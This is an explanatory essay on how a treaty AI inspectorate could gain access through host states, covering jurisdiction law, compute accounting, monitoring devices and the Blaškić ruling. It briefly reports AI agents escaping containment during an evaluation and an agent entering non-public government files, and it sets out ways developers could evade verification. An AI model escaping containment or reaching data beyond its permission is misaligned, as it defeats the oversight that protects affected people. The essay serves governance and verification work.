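# Enforcing international AI inspection powers through host states

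## Why an international inspector depends on the host state

Under international inspection of AI development, an inspectorate created by treaty would check how companies build their most capable AI models. Its inspectors would want to examine the work before a model is released, including the training run, which is the computation in which a model learns from data, and the logs that the machines keep of it. Sometimes they would want to enter the data centre. No such body exists, but in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and for a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

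Several of the year's worst incidents happened during development, which is one reason to examine that stage as well as finished products. *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, published by Biometric Update, reports that in a July evaluation, AI agents (systems that act through software tools without a person directing each step) escaped containment at OpenAI and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal. Both incidents occurred in testing, before the systems had customers. Australia could review what had happened on its own portal, but to examine the developer's side it would have needed help from OpenAI or from the state where OpenAI's machines were located.

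Suppose the treaty exists, and an inspector arrives at a privately owned data centre where she suspects an undeclared training run. Every party to the treaty has accepted her mandate, but the manager refuses to let her in. She has no power to break in or arrest him. If she calls the police, the officers who come will be the host state's, acting under its law. If that law does not cover AI inspections, they have no grounds to make the manager let her in, and they may well ask her to leave.

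### The territorial rule

*Enforcement jurisdiction* is the power to compel by force or official act, and a state normally holds it alone on its own territory. The classic authority for this rule is a judgment about a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926, the French steamer Lotus collided with the Turkish steamer Bozkourt in the Aegean, and several Turkish nationals died. Turkey arrested Demons, an officer of the Lotus, after the ship reached Constantinople. France objected that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

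Turkey won in 1927, but the passage that matters for inspection is a restriction. In *The Case of the SS “Lotus”* the judges held that, unless some rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state". The permission can come from custom or from a treaty. The judges added that a state remains free, at home, to deal with acts that took place abroad, and this was Turkey's position, since it had seized Demons in a Turkish port. (A 1958 treaty later gave collision cases like this one to the ship's flag state or the officer's own state. The restriction on acting in foreign territory survived.)

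An international inspectorate is in a weaker position than a state. France had police and courts on its own territory, but an international body has only the powers that states confer on it, and inspection bodies have no police. States can agree in advance by treaty that inspectors may enter, which supplies the permission the Lotus judges had in mind and makes the visit lawful as between those states. But if the data centre's manager blocks the inspectors, only the host state, the one on whose territory the data centre stands, can lawfully move the manager out of the way.

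### Who owes the duty

A treaty binds the states that join it, so a company that inspectors want to visit ordinarily has no obligation to the inspectorate. If the host state has promised inspectors access and they do not get in, the state has broken the treaty, but the company may have broken no law. The company has a duty of its own when national law imposes one, usually through implementing legislation, a statute that turns the state's promise into rules for people and firms. The inspectorate also could not sue the company before the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties to contentious cases there. Even over states, the court's jurisdiction depends on their consent.

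The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states and its own inspectors, but no national enforcement to back it when it deals with AI companies. In March 2026 it published a report on AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention, out of concern that AI tools could make harmful chemicals easier to design. It would like AI companies to work with it, but it cannot compel a private company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations for outside review, as Sofi points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (2026). It also cannot require the company to disclose what it learned from red-teaming (attacking its own model to find weaknesses) or to consult the OPCW before releasing a new version. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead advertised for their own weapons specialists, whom Sofi compares to treaty verification officers, except that they answer to a board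 and a chief executive.

There are two gaps between an expert body and the companies, though Sofi describes them as one. First, the United States has not promised the OPCW any access to model evaluations, because the convention concerns chemicals and not AI models. Second, no law in force obliges the company to grant such access. A new treaty could close the first gap without closing the second.

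National laws place some duties on AI developers, but these are limited and are owed to authorities other than an international inspector. California's SB 53 and parts of the EU AI Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing risk, and New York's RAISE Act will add similar obligations in 2027. Sofi notes that none of these laws specifically covers the weapons evaluations that interest the OPCW. An international inspector could read the published frameworks, as anyone could, but could not enforce them in a California court.

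A government has enforcement jurisdiction over companies within its reach, but no international organisation has a comparable power over any AI company. In June 2026, a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a reported bypass of their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update treats the episode as a lesson about identity checks, and notes that it raised questions about the evidence for the order and how anyone could review it.

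### Three routes to access

An inspectorate can seek entry to a site through an order to the state, an order to the company, or the company's consent.

The inspectorate can order the host state to provide access, and the government then uses its own law to make the company comply. A regulator first writes to the company. If the company still refuses, a judge issues a warrant and, as a last resort, police accompany the inspectors. This route is useful because it ends with someone who has the legal authority to force entry. However, every step depends on a government that may not want the inspection to happen, perhaps because it relies on the company's models or shares the company's fear of losing secrets.

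An inspectorate can send an order directly to a company without first going through the government. The order specifies the records or the site and may attach a penalty. States have to agree beforehand that such orders bind private parties, and some authority has to collect any fine. The European Commission can already demand documents from AI developers in this way under the EU AI Act, but it can rely on member states' courts to enforce its decisions, which a new AI inspectorate could not do at first. In the Blaškić case of 1997, the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to decide whether its orders should go to states or to individuals, and it decided largely on the basis of who could be compelled to obey.

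Inspection by consent needs the least law. The owner invites the inspectors in, and no compulsion is needed as long as the host state does not object. Outsiders mostly get into AI companies this way today. Evaluation teams already work with the leading developers, but "on a limited, precarious and often remote basis", according to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026). On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and pledged to bring a third-party evaluation team into the company's offices, with desks, badges and access to its training and safety procedures. The evaluators would have the right to publish their main findings without editorial control by Anthropic, including on "the access they received or didn't receive". Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support.

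The evaluators' right to report a refusal is the most useful part of this pledge. If Anthropic denied them access, they could tell the public but could not force the company to let them in. Anthropic can also withdraw the whole arrangement, and AI companies have dropped safety commitments before. Ough recalls that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures before a model crossed a capability threshold, but in February 2026 it replaced that commitment with non-binding public goals. Sofi quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explaining that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The same reasoning would apply to an inspection that takes up one company's time and exposes its secrets while its competitors admit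 no inspectors.

Ough sees one reason Amodei's offer might last, which is that it could discourage legislators from regulating the companies. If so, the companies' consent depends partly on the threat of compulsion, which has to come from a state.

### Host state and home state

A data centre's host state is often different from the company's *home state*, the country where the company is incorporated or managed. In November 2026 President Donald Trump was looking to ban US companies from building AI data centres abroad, as Hale reported in *We're going to keep it all in this country* (2026). He singled out a proposed data centre in Finland, according to Mollman (2026) in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*.

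The split between the state that hosts a site and the state where the company is based matters most when only one of them has joined the treaty. If Finland were a party and the United States were not, Finnish police could get inspectors into a US company's site in Finland, but the inspectors would have no access to the engineers and documents at headquarters. If only the United States were a party, it could order the company to hand over records that it controls, but it could not send an inspector into a Finnish building without Finland's agreement.

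Home states can act on sites abroad, as the United States did in November 2026. Chinese firms had been renting computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere that run on US hardware the firms could not lawfully import. On 16 November Washington moved to close this loophole by requiring operators in any country to get a US licence before renting out advanced computing power on a large scale to firms headquartered in China, Macau or other places under US embargo, according to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*. The United States can do this without being the home state of the data centre's owner, because its power comes from control over the chips.

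Under the Lotus judgment, the United States can write a rule about conduct in a foreign data centre and punish a breach from home, for instance by cutting off the supply of chips, but its officials still need the host government's permission to go in and count the machines. This complicates an inspectorate's work because a single training run may involve a Chinese developer, a Southeast Asian host and US export law, and each government holds a different part of what inspectors would need.

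On 20 November, Trump threatened to put a "tremendous tax" on US companies that build abroad. Mollman reported that Trump had not yet discussed the idea with his officials and did not say how it would work. If the tax ever became law, it would push more of these sites back to the United States, so the host and home state would more often be the same government.

### Where things stand in late 2026

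Binding rules for AI developers are national or European, and they vary a good deal. In a paper dated 16 November and summarised by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University compared the United States, the European Union and Saudi Arabia. The measures he found range from a voluntary federal process under US Executive Order 14409 to binding duties under California law and the EU AI Act.

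Congress is considering several stronger bills, and Kyler (2026) lists the main ones in an opinion column, *Legislation to control AI is promising*. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department and would let the government halt the deployment of higher-risk models. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model that threatens catastrophic harm. Another bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had safeguards in place. On Kyler's description, all of these powers would go to US agencies, and none of the bills provides for an international inspector. They could still help one, because a treaty body would need to work with a regulator in the host state that has the power to obtain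 records and stop a deployment.

Governments talk to each other a lot about AI, but they have no right of entry for inspections. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They then agreed on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Both official statements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments set the next round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話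 登場*.

The incident channel would not let either side check what the other reports. Neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In Shenzhen that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with that agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

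A French-led declaration of November 2026 is unusual because companies endorsed it alongside states. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere joined governments that include Canada, Japan, Norway and the Netherlands in promising more information sharing and early warning of serious incidents. The promise is not binding, and the planned public repository of risk assessments would hold only non-sensitive information, leaving out the sensitive material an inspector would most need to see. In the Global News article *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, did not object to the text but said that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

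The United Nations General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, to build support for a larger dialogue in May 2027. The obstacle to anything firmer is the United States, home to Anthropic and OpenAI, which abstained from the September call for an oversight body, as Hallas reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November, Trump said that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran reported in *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He has also said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two remarks are compatible if he meant rules that each government makes for itself. In that case, a treaty inspectorate would still lack the cooperation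 of the host state it needs most.

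## What AI inspectors would need to see, and who holds it

Even if a host state's police will open any door the inspectors name, the inspectors would still have to know what to ask for, and some of the records they need may be in another country.

Most verification schemes begin with a declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), proposes that companies that own or use thousands of AI chips should confidentially report their clusters and what they ran on them. Inspectors would then check that the declared work happened as described and followed the rules, and that the company left out no large piece of work. Omissions are harder to catch than false entries, because no single document can prove that something did not happen.

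### A declared training run

A developer declares that it has trained a model with 10¹² parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on 2 × 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words). As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate that such a run takes six FLOP (arithmetic operations on a chip) per parameter for each token, two to run the token through the model and four to work out how to adjust the model.

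6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The developer says it used 50,000 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. That speed is roughly 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Together the chips perform 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At that rate, the run takes 6 million seconds, or about 69 days, and uses 83 million chip-hours.

An inspector can also calculate this total from the records of the cloud provider, the company that rents out the computing power. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how a provider could calculate a customer's usage by multiplying each chip's peak rate by its utilization (the share of the peak it achieves), the number of seconds and the number of chips. The paper describes this method for US export controls, but it works for any declared run. Here the calculation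 is 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (6 × 10⁶) × 50,000, which again comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶. Because the other estimate comes from the developer's code, a developer that lies about the size of its run needs the provider to lie as well.

Utilization is the weak point in this calculation. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the engineering, and that outsiders have no simple way to deduce it. A cautious inspector would assume that the developer used its chips efficiently, because otherwise a company could claim low utilization and use the unaccounted-for computing capacity for something else.

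Suppose she assumes 50% utilization. The declared run should then have needed only 67 million chip-hours, which leaves nearly 17 million unexplained. At that utilization, those hours are enough for 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the declared run. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The unexplained hours would allow thirty times that much, though mediocre engineering may be the only cause of the discrepancy. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a developer reach the assumed efficiency, but this would mean giving the developer technology.

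### Evidence inside the data centre

A chip inventory lists the chips on site by serial number and rack. Inspectors can use it to work out how much computing the site could do, but not what the chips did. The data centre's owner or the cloud provider keeps the list. The chip maker has its own sales records, but chips often pass through distributors and resellers afterwards. Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the servers are fakes, a random sample of 300 servers will include at least one fake about 95% of the time.

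Fake servers can be convincing. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle AI chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers that had already left. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of the people who meet them against a list sent in advance, and to confirm that the equipment works. Each advanced chip also contains a unique secret key, which is much harder to copy than a sticker and which inspectors can test while the chip is running.

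Inspectors can use power and cooling data to estimate how heavily the site's chips were used. On Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 MW, so the declared run should appear as a steady load of around 50 MW for 69 days. The utility has the readings from the main meter, and the building's owner has more detailed readings from inside. The cooling records should match both, since nearly all the electricity turns into heat. An owner could bypass the utility's meter by using its own generators, or blame the load on another business that runs day and night, such as cryptocurrency mining. Power is also an imprecise guide to the number of operations, because the ratio between them changes with the type of work, the temperature and the age of the chips.

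The network layout matters because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly and at high speed, while a finished model can answer users' questions on small groups of chips with only low-bandwidth connections between the groups. Inspectors can therefore tell from the cabling which chips could have taken part in the same run. The cloud provider normally has the network map, and the building's owner has the construction plans. Either could hand over an old version, and technicians could move cables after the inspectors leave. A room of chips could also be missing from the plans. Nuclear inspectors guard against hidden rooms by checking a plant's design during construction, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

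The job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, logs which job ran on which chips, for how long and for which customer. An inspector can use these logs to match the 50,000 chips to the declared run day by day. The cloud provider usually has the logs, but if the developer rents bare machines and runs its own scheduler, the provider may know only that it rented out the machines.

Whoever runs the scheduler can edit its logs. The best check is to compare them with records kept for another purpose, such as bills. A provider that charged for 83 million chip-hours will struggle to explain logs that add up to 40 million. A developer can also split a run among several providers, so that each set of logs is accurate but none covers the whole run. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want providers to share information with each other, as banks do to detect fraud.

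### Evidence the developer controls

With the training code and data, inspectors could confirm the number of parameters and tokens, and check whether the training run broke any rules on training data. The developer is likely to resist handing over the code and data because they are some of its most valuable property. It could also hand over code it never ran.

Checkpoints are copies of the model that the developer saves at intervals during training, and inspectors can use them to test the code. They load one checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data for a short stretch, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. A close match is good but not conclusive evidence that the training took place as declared, because a developer might fabricate checkpoints that pass the test, for instance by planting precomputed values in the training data. Inspectors also need to have the checkpoints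 to run the test, and a developer who hasn't declared a model won't volunteer them. The cloud provider may have the files on its disks, but if the developer has encrypted them, only the developer can open them.

Evaluation records describe how the model performed in tests, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon. The developer has them, as do any outside evaluators it gave access to. A developer could cheat by submitting a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes checking that the code and weights (the learned parameters) of the model under test match those in training or in use. It also warns that the science of evaluation is at an early stage, so inspectors may have the right model and still be unable to measure the property they care about.

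Staff can tell inspectors if a company's files are false. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so there are many possible witnesses. But a company could coach its employees or confine a violation to a small, loyal group, and the number of witnesses will fall if AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues recommend regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, which would make it harder for an employer or a government to silence someone who wants to talk.

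### A second block of chips

Suppose the inspectors find 100,000 powered chips in the building, twice the number in the declaration. The extra 50,000 could have performed another 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP over the same 69 days at the same efficiency. That is enough to train a second model like the declared one, or to train the declared one on twice as many tokens. The extra chips do not prove a breach, because the cloud provider may have rented them to other customers, the developer may have used them to run finished models, or they may have been idle.

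Power readings would show whether the chips were idle, because idle chips draw far less power than busy ones. If the site drew 100 MW throughout, the second block was working. The cabling would show whether those chips could have trained a large model together, and inspectors should be able to identify the customer from the logs and bills. They would then ask whether the customer's explanation is plausible. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

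If the explanation fails, the inspectors have to work out whether to blame the developer or the provider. Baker and colleagues propose a duty to report. A cloud provider should normally notice a violation on its own machines before foreign inspectors do, so if it doesn't report the violation, it may be complicit. They apply the same reasoning to the host government.

The extra chips might also be in an undeclared building. In the research Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, satellite images reliably revealed data centres above 10 MW, mostly because of their cooling equipment, and 50,000 chips would need 50 MW. But the satellite finding comes from a single analysis and assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could still be deliberately hidden. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading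 AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for twenty clusters of 50,000.

### Three states and one training run

The declared run becomes harder to inspect when it crosses borders. Suppose the developer has its legal seat in one country, its home state. It rents the chips from a company that owns a data centre in a second country, the host state. That company keeps its logs on servers in a third country, called the storage state here. If everyone cooperates, the inspectors can ask for what they need to see. The table lists who would have to act if someone refused.

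| Evidence | Who controls it | State that must act after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, cabling and on-site meters | Data centre owner | Host state |
| Main electricity meter | Utility | Host state |
| Scheduler logs and bills | Data centre owner | Host state to order the owner to produce them; storage state to search the servers |
| Training code and evaluation records | Developer | Home state |
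| Checkpoints | Developer has the keys; the disks are in the data centre | Home state for the keys; host state for the disks |
| Testimony | Engineers and technicians | The state where each person is |
| Chip sales records | Chip maker | The maker's own state, possibly a fourth |

The logs are the least certain case. The data centre's owner can probably retrieve its own files from abroad, so ordering the owner to hand them over may be enough. If the owner refuses and the inspectors want the servers themselves, only the state where the servers are located can seize them.

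Inspectors would need help from both the host state and the developer's home state to examine checkpoints. Police in the host state could seize every disk in the data centre and still be unable to read the files, because the developer holds the encryption keys in its home state. The two governments would also have to act at about the same time, because once police arrive at the data centre, someone at the developer's headquarters could start deleting records.

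As with the proposed site in Finland, inspectors would get only part of the evidence if one of these states stayed out of the treaty. If the home state stayed out, they could establish that 50,000 chips ran for 69 days, but not what model the chips produced. If the host state stayed out, they could not count the second block of chips.

### What devices can do in place of a visit

Researchers have looked for ways to collect some of this evidence without sending anyone into the building, and video is the simplest. Avellar and Grunewald describe a walkthrough in which an employee carries a camera while the inspector asks to see, for example, a certain rack or a code held up to the lens. The requests have to be unpredictable, because software can now replace a live feed with a synthetic one. Between visits, fixed cameras in tamper-evident housings can watch the chips, with each camera in view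 of another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already uses cameras in such housings to watch nuclear material.

Inspectors could also have chips sent to them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that US officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy. An owner that had smuggled the chips abroad would probably miss the deadline. Data centres already replace failed chips, about 0.45% a year in one study, so removing a few more would cause little disruption.

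Timing a signal can also help check a chip's location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that returns one very quickly must be close to the server that sent it. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The method works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, and it does not show what the chip is computing.

To learn what the chips are computing, inspectors need access to data. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a network tap, a device that copies or intercepts traffic on a cable, to cover every data line between a data centre and the outside world. The tap rewrites the parts of each data packet that could hide a message and evens out the timing, which could also carry one. It then calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that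 changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where computers re-run the work without revealing the contents. With 3,200 random checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreported one record in a thousand.

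This tap would make it hard to get a model out of the building over the network, but it would not stop the second block from training one. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They think a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design also depends on someone guarding the site, since a single untapped cable would defeat it.

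On-chip attestation would make chips produce the evidence. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Baker and colleagues expect this to give the clearest view of a chip's work, but they doubt that today's chips are secure enough. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken security features made by leading companies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

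Re-running samples of a declared computation requires a small cluster that both sides trust. The developer must be sure its model will not leak, and the inspectors must be sure the hardware is not rigged. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and operate the computers while the developer controls what leaves the room. They list building such clusters among the field's unsolved problems.

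In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation with existing tools, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also expect most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research, but say access can often make up for missing technology, since inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspection as usable now, though inspections take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Where no method is good enough, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors or approved devices to keep checking that they stay off.

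For the next few years, inspectors will depend more on entry than they would with mature technology. Even with finished devices, they would still need the host state, because someone has to enter private property to attach the power meters, splice the taps into the fibre, open a sample of devices to look for tampering and replace the ones that break. An owner can also unplug a device, and the inspectors would then know that they had lost the signal without knowing why.

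Satellites can observe a building without anyone's permission, but only from the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten note that aircraft need access to the state's airspace and that obtaining power records requires the utility's cooperation. They don't analyze law or sovereignty, but acknowledge that these may become obstacles before the technical limits do.

Permanent monitoring of private premises has a precedent. In the United States, as the draft treaty notes, meat producers may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site. The inspectors have this power because US law makes their presence a condition of doing business. A host state could similarly forbid data centre owners to run their chips unless the inspectorate's devices are in place and working.

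## Whether the order goes to the state or to the person: the Blaškić ruling

If a host state has made no such rule, inspectors who want a company's logs must choose whether to address their order to the government, the official in charge of AI regulation or the engineer who keeps the logs. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN Security Council created in 1993, faced much the same choice in the Blaškić case, when it wanted wartime military records. Its ruling did not concern AI, so it can guide the drafting of an AI treaty but would not bind an inspectorate.

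### The subpoenas to Croatia

Prosecutors charged Tihomir Blaškić, a general in the Bosnian Croat forces, as a commander with crimes against humanity and violations of the laws of war. To convict him, they had to show who gave the orders and who knew of the crimes, and some of that evidence was in archives in Croatia. On 15 January 1997, Judge Gabrielle Kirk McDonald issued subpoenas for documents to Croatia and to its defence minister, Gojko Šušak. *The Problem of Obtaining Evidence for International Criminal Courts* (Cogan 2000) quotes the subpoena to Croatia, which demanded, among other things, all orders addressed to Blaškić and all defence ministry documents reflecting the presence of Croatian troops in Bosnia over more than two and a half years.

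Croatia said it was ready to cooperate but denied that the tribunal could subpoena a sovereign state. It handed over some of the papers. According to the ICTY's *Decision on the Objection of the Republic of Croatia* (1997), it claimed that many of the others did not exist or that it could not provide them because the request was so broad. In that decision, issued on 18 July, McDonald and two colleagues upheld the subpoenas. They reasoned partly from the powers of national courts, which can compel people to produce documents when a fair trial requires it, and thought a war crimes tribunal could hardly have less power.

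On 29 October the tribunal's Appeals Chamber unanimously quashed both subpoenas. In the ICTY's *Judgement on the Request of the Republic of Croatia for Review* (1997), the appeal judges criticised the comparison with national courts as a "domestic analogy". A national court can give orders to a minister because both belong to the same state, whereas an international court deals with sovereign states that have no government above them. Antonio Cassese, who presided over the appeal, had made the point to the UN General Assembly in 1995, when he compared the tribunal to "a giant who has no arms and no legs", with state authorities as its artificial limbs (quoted in Chaumette, *The ICTY's Power to Subpoena Individuals, to Issue Binding Orders*, 2004).

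### What each addressee could receive

The two sets of judges also disagreed about what "subpoena" meant. McDonald and her colleagues took it to mean any binding order, with or without a penalty. The appeal judges used the common-law meaning, an order under threat of penalty, and decided that only private individuals could receive one.

The tribunal could give a state a binding order but could not punish it for disobeying. Its statute required every UN member, whether or not it had taken part in the war, to comply with orders "without undue delay". The statute gave the tribunal no power to punish states, and the judges refused to infer one, since the drafters would have included it if they had wanted it. The judges also said that international law has no criminal penalties for states. If a state disobeyed, they could formally find that it had broken its duty and report this to the Security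 Council, without recommending a response. Other states could then press the offender to comply, alone or together.

The judges also wanted prosecutors and defence lawyers to ask a government for help first, and to ask a judge for an order only if it declined.

The ICTY could not issue Šušak a subpoena or a binding order, because a minister acting in his official role is an instrument of the state. International law lets each state decide which of its officials will carry out an obligation, and it attributes what they do in office to the state. The judges also saw no practical use in summoning him, because he could not defy a government order to refuse, and the government could make him comply if he was refusing on his own initiative.

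The judges made an exception for cases where a government wants to comply but cannot control the official who has the papers. The tribunal could then treat the official as a private person and subpoena him. It could also call officials to testify about what they saw or heard outside their official duties. The judges gave the example of a colonel who, on a routine transfer, overhears a general ordering troops to shell civilians. The colonel would have to testify, but not if he had been there on an official mission to inspect the troops' conduct.

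An AI inspectorate would have to apply the same distinction to its witnesses. If an official at a national regulator held a developer's evaluation records as part of her job, the inspectorate would have to address its order to her government, not to her. If she had earlier worked for the developer and seen an undeclared training run there, it could order her to describe what she saw. The manager of a government-owned data centre would also count as an official. Direct orders to individuals therefore become less useful as states take over more AI development.

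Private individuals were the easiest case, since Croatia and the prosecutor both accepted that the tribunal could subpoena them. The judges based this power on the tribunal's purpose and on its statute, which let the prosecutor question witnesses and collect evidence and let judges issue whatever orders a trial required. The judges referred to individuals and did not discuss companies.

### Acts a person can perform alone

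Even when the tribunal could give orders to individuals, it could not always send them directly. On-site investigations, searches, arrests and the seizure of evidence may need a country's police, prosecutors or courts, so the tribunal had to go through the national authorities for these unless national law or a special agreement let it act by itself. The judges made an exception for the states of the former Yugoslavia, where the tribunal could carry out on-site investigations itself, because some of the authorities there might be implicated in the crimes and a witness might be afraid to talk with an official in the room.

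A person can give a statement, hand over documents or videotapes, or travel to The Hague without any help from the police. Even for these acts, the tribunal would normally go through the national authorities. But it could write directly to the person if national law allowed it, or if the authorities had been asked to help and were obstructing the tribunal. Elsewhere in the judgment, the ICTY judges seem to go a little further: they mention cases where the tribunal approaches someone directly from the outset because it assumes the state would obstruct it.

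National laws differed on how much direct contact they allowed. Australia, France and the United Kingdom, among others, wanted every request to go through a central office. Austria let the tribunal send witnesses summonses by post, hear them and inspect places on Austrian territory, as long as it told the foreign ministry the time and subject beforehand. An AI inspectorate would benefit from a law like Austria's in each host state, because it would have to give notice but not get permission. But the Austrian law, as the judges quote it, includes no power to force entry.

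Entering a data centre against the owner's will, removing disks, and splicing a monitoring device into the owner's cables all belong with searches and seizures, so the inspectorate would have to go to the host state for them. Scheduler logs belong with documents, because the person who keeps them can copy and send them. A developer's employee could likewise hand over the keys to encrypted checkpoints, and a technician could carry a camera along the racks. If the host state's law permitted direct orders, the inspectorate could go straight to these people without waiting for a ministry to act.

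Direct orders have drawbacks that searches don't. An order for logs shows the company what the inspectors suspect and gives it time to edit the logs, while a search can be made without warning. The inspectors would also have to rely on the addressee to send the real files. An engineer might be willing to help but forbidden to by her employer or by national law. At the Blaškić hearing, the prosecutor argued that a witness forbidden by national law to help could obey the tribunal and disobey that law, which would be invalid under international law. The judges quoted the prosecutor with approval and held that individuals had a duty to comply. But a witness who complied could still be punished in the country whose law she had broken.

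If the individual refused, the judges again preferred national remedies, which they expected to work faster. Several countries had passed laws that punished disobedience to the tribunal in the same way as disobedience to their own courts. Failing that, the tribunal could hold the person in contempt. In another case, against Duško Tadić, it issued summonses in 1996 that warned of a fine of up to $10,000 or six months in prison. Defence lawyers delivered them by hand, and the witnesses came and testified.

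The tribunal could try someone for contempt in their absence, provided it respected their right to a fair trial, but it would need a state to arrest them before it could imprison them. The judges pointed out that it helps to tell the national authorities about a subpoena when it is issued, because they can then enforce it. If the tribunal didn't tell them, it could only bring contempt proceedings. An inspectorate isn't a court, so it couldn't punish contempt unless its treaty set up a way to do so.

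### How specific an order has to be

Croatia complained that the original subpoena resembled American pre-trial discovery, in which one side can demand whole categories of documents from the other. The appeal judges set four conditions for ordering a state to produce documents.

1. It has to identify specific documents and not broad categories. A party that doesn't know a document's title, date or author may leave these out if it explains why, but it must still identify the document in some other way.
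2. It has to give brief reasons why the documents are relevant to the trial. If full reasons would give away a party's strategy, general grounds are enough.
3. It must not be unduly onerous. A party can't ask for hundreds of documents when finding and checking them would overtax the national authorities without good reason.
4. It has to give the state enough time to comply.

An inspectorate could meet these conditions once it had a specific suspicion. In the earlier example, inspectors could request the scheduler's records for the second block of 50,000 chips over the 69 days of the declared run, and explain that those chips were undeclared. The files might have millions of entries, but exporting them takes far less work than searching a ministry's paper archive, so the request would probably meet the third condition.

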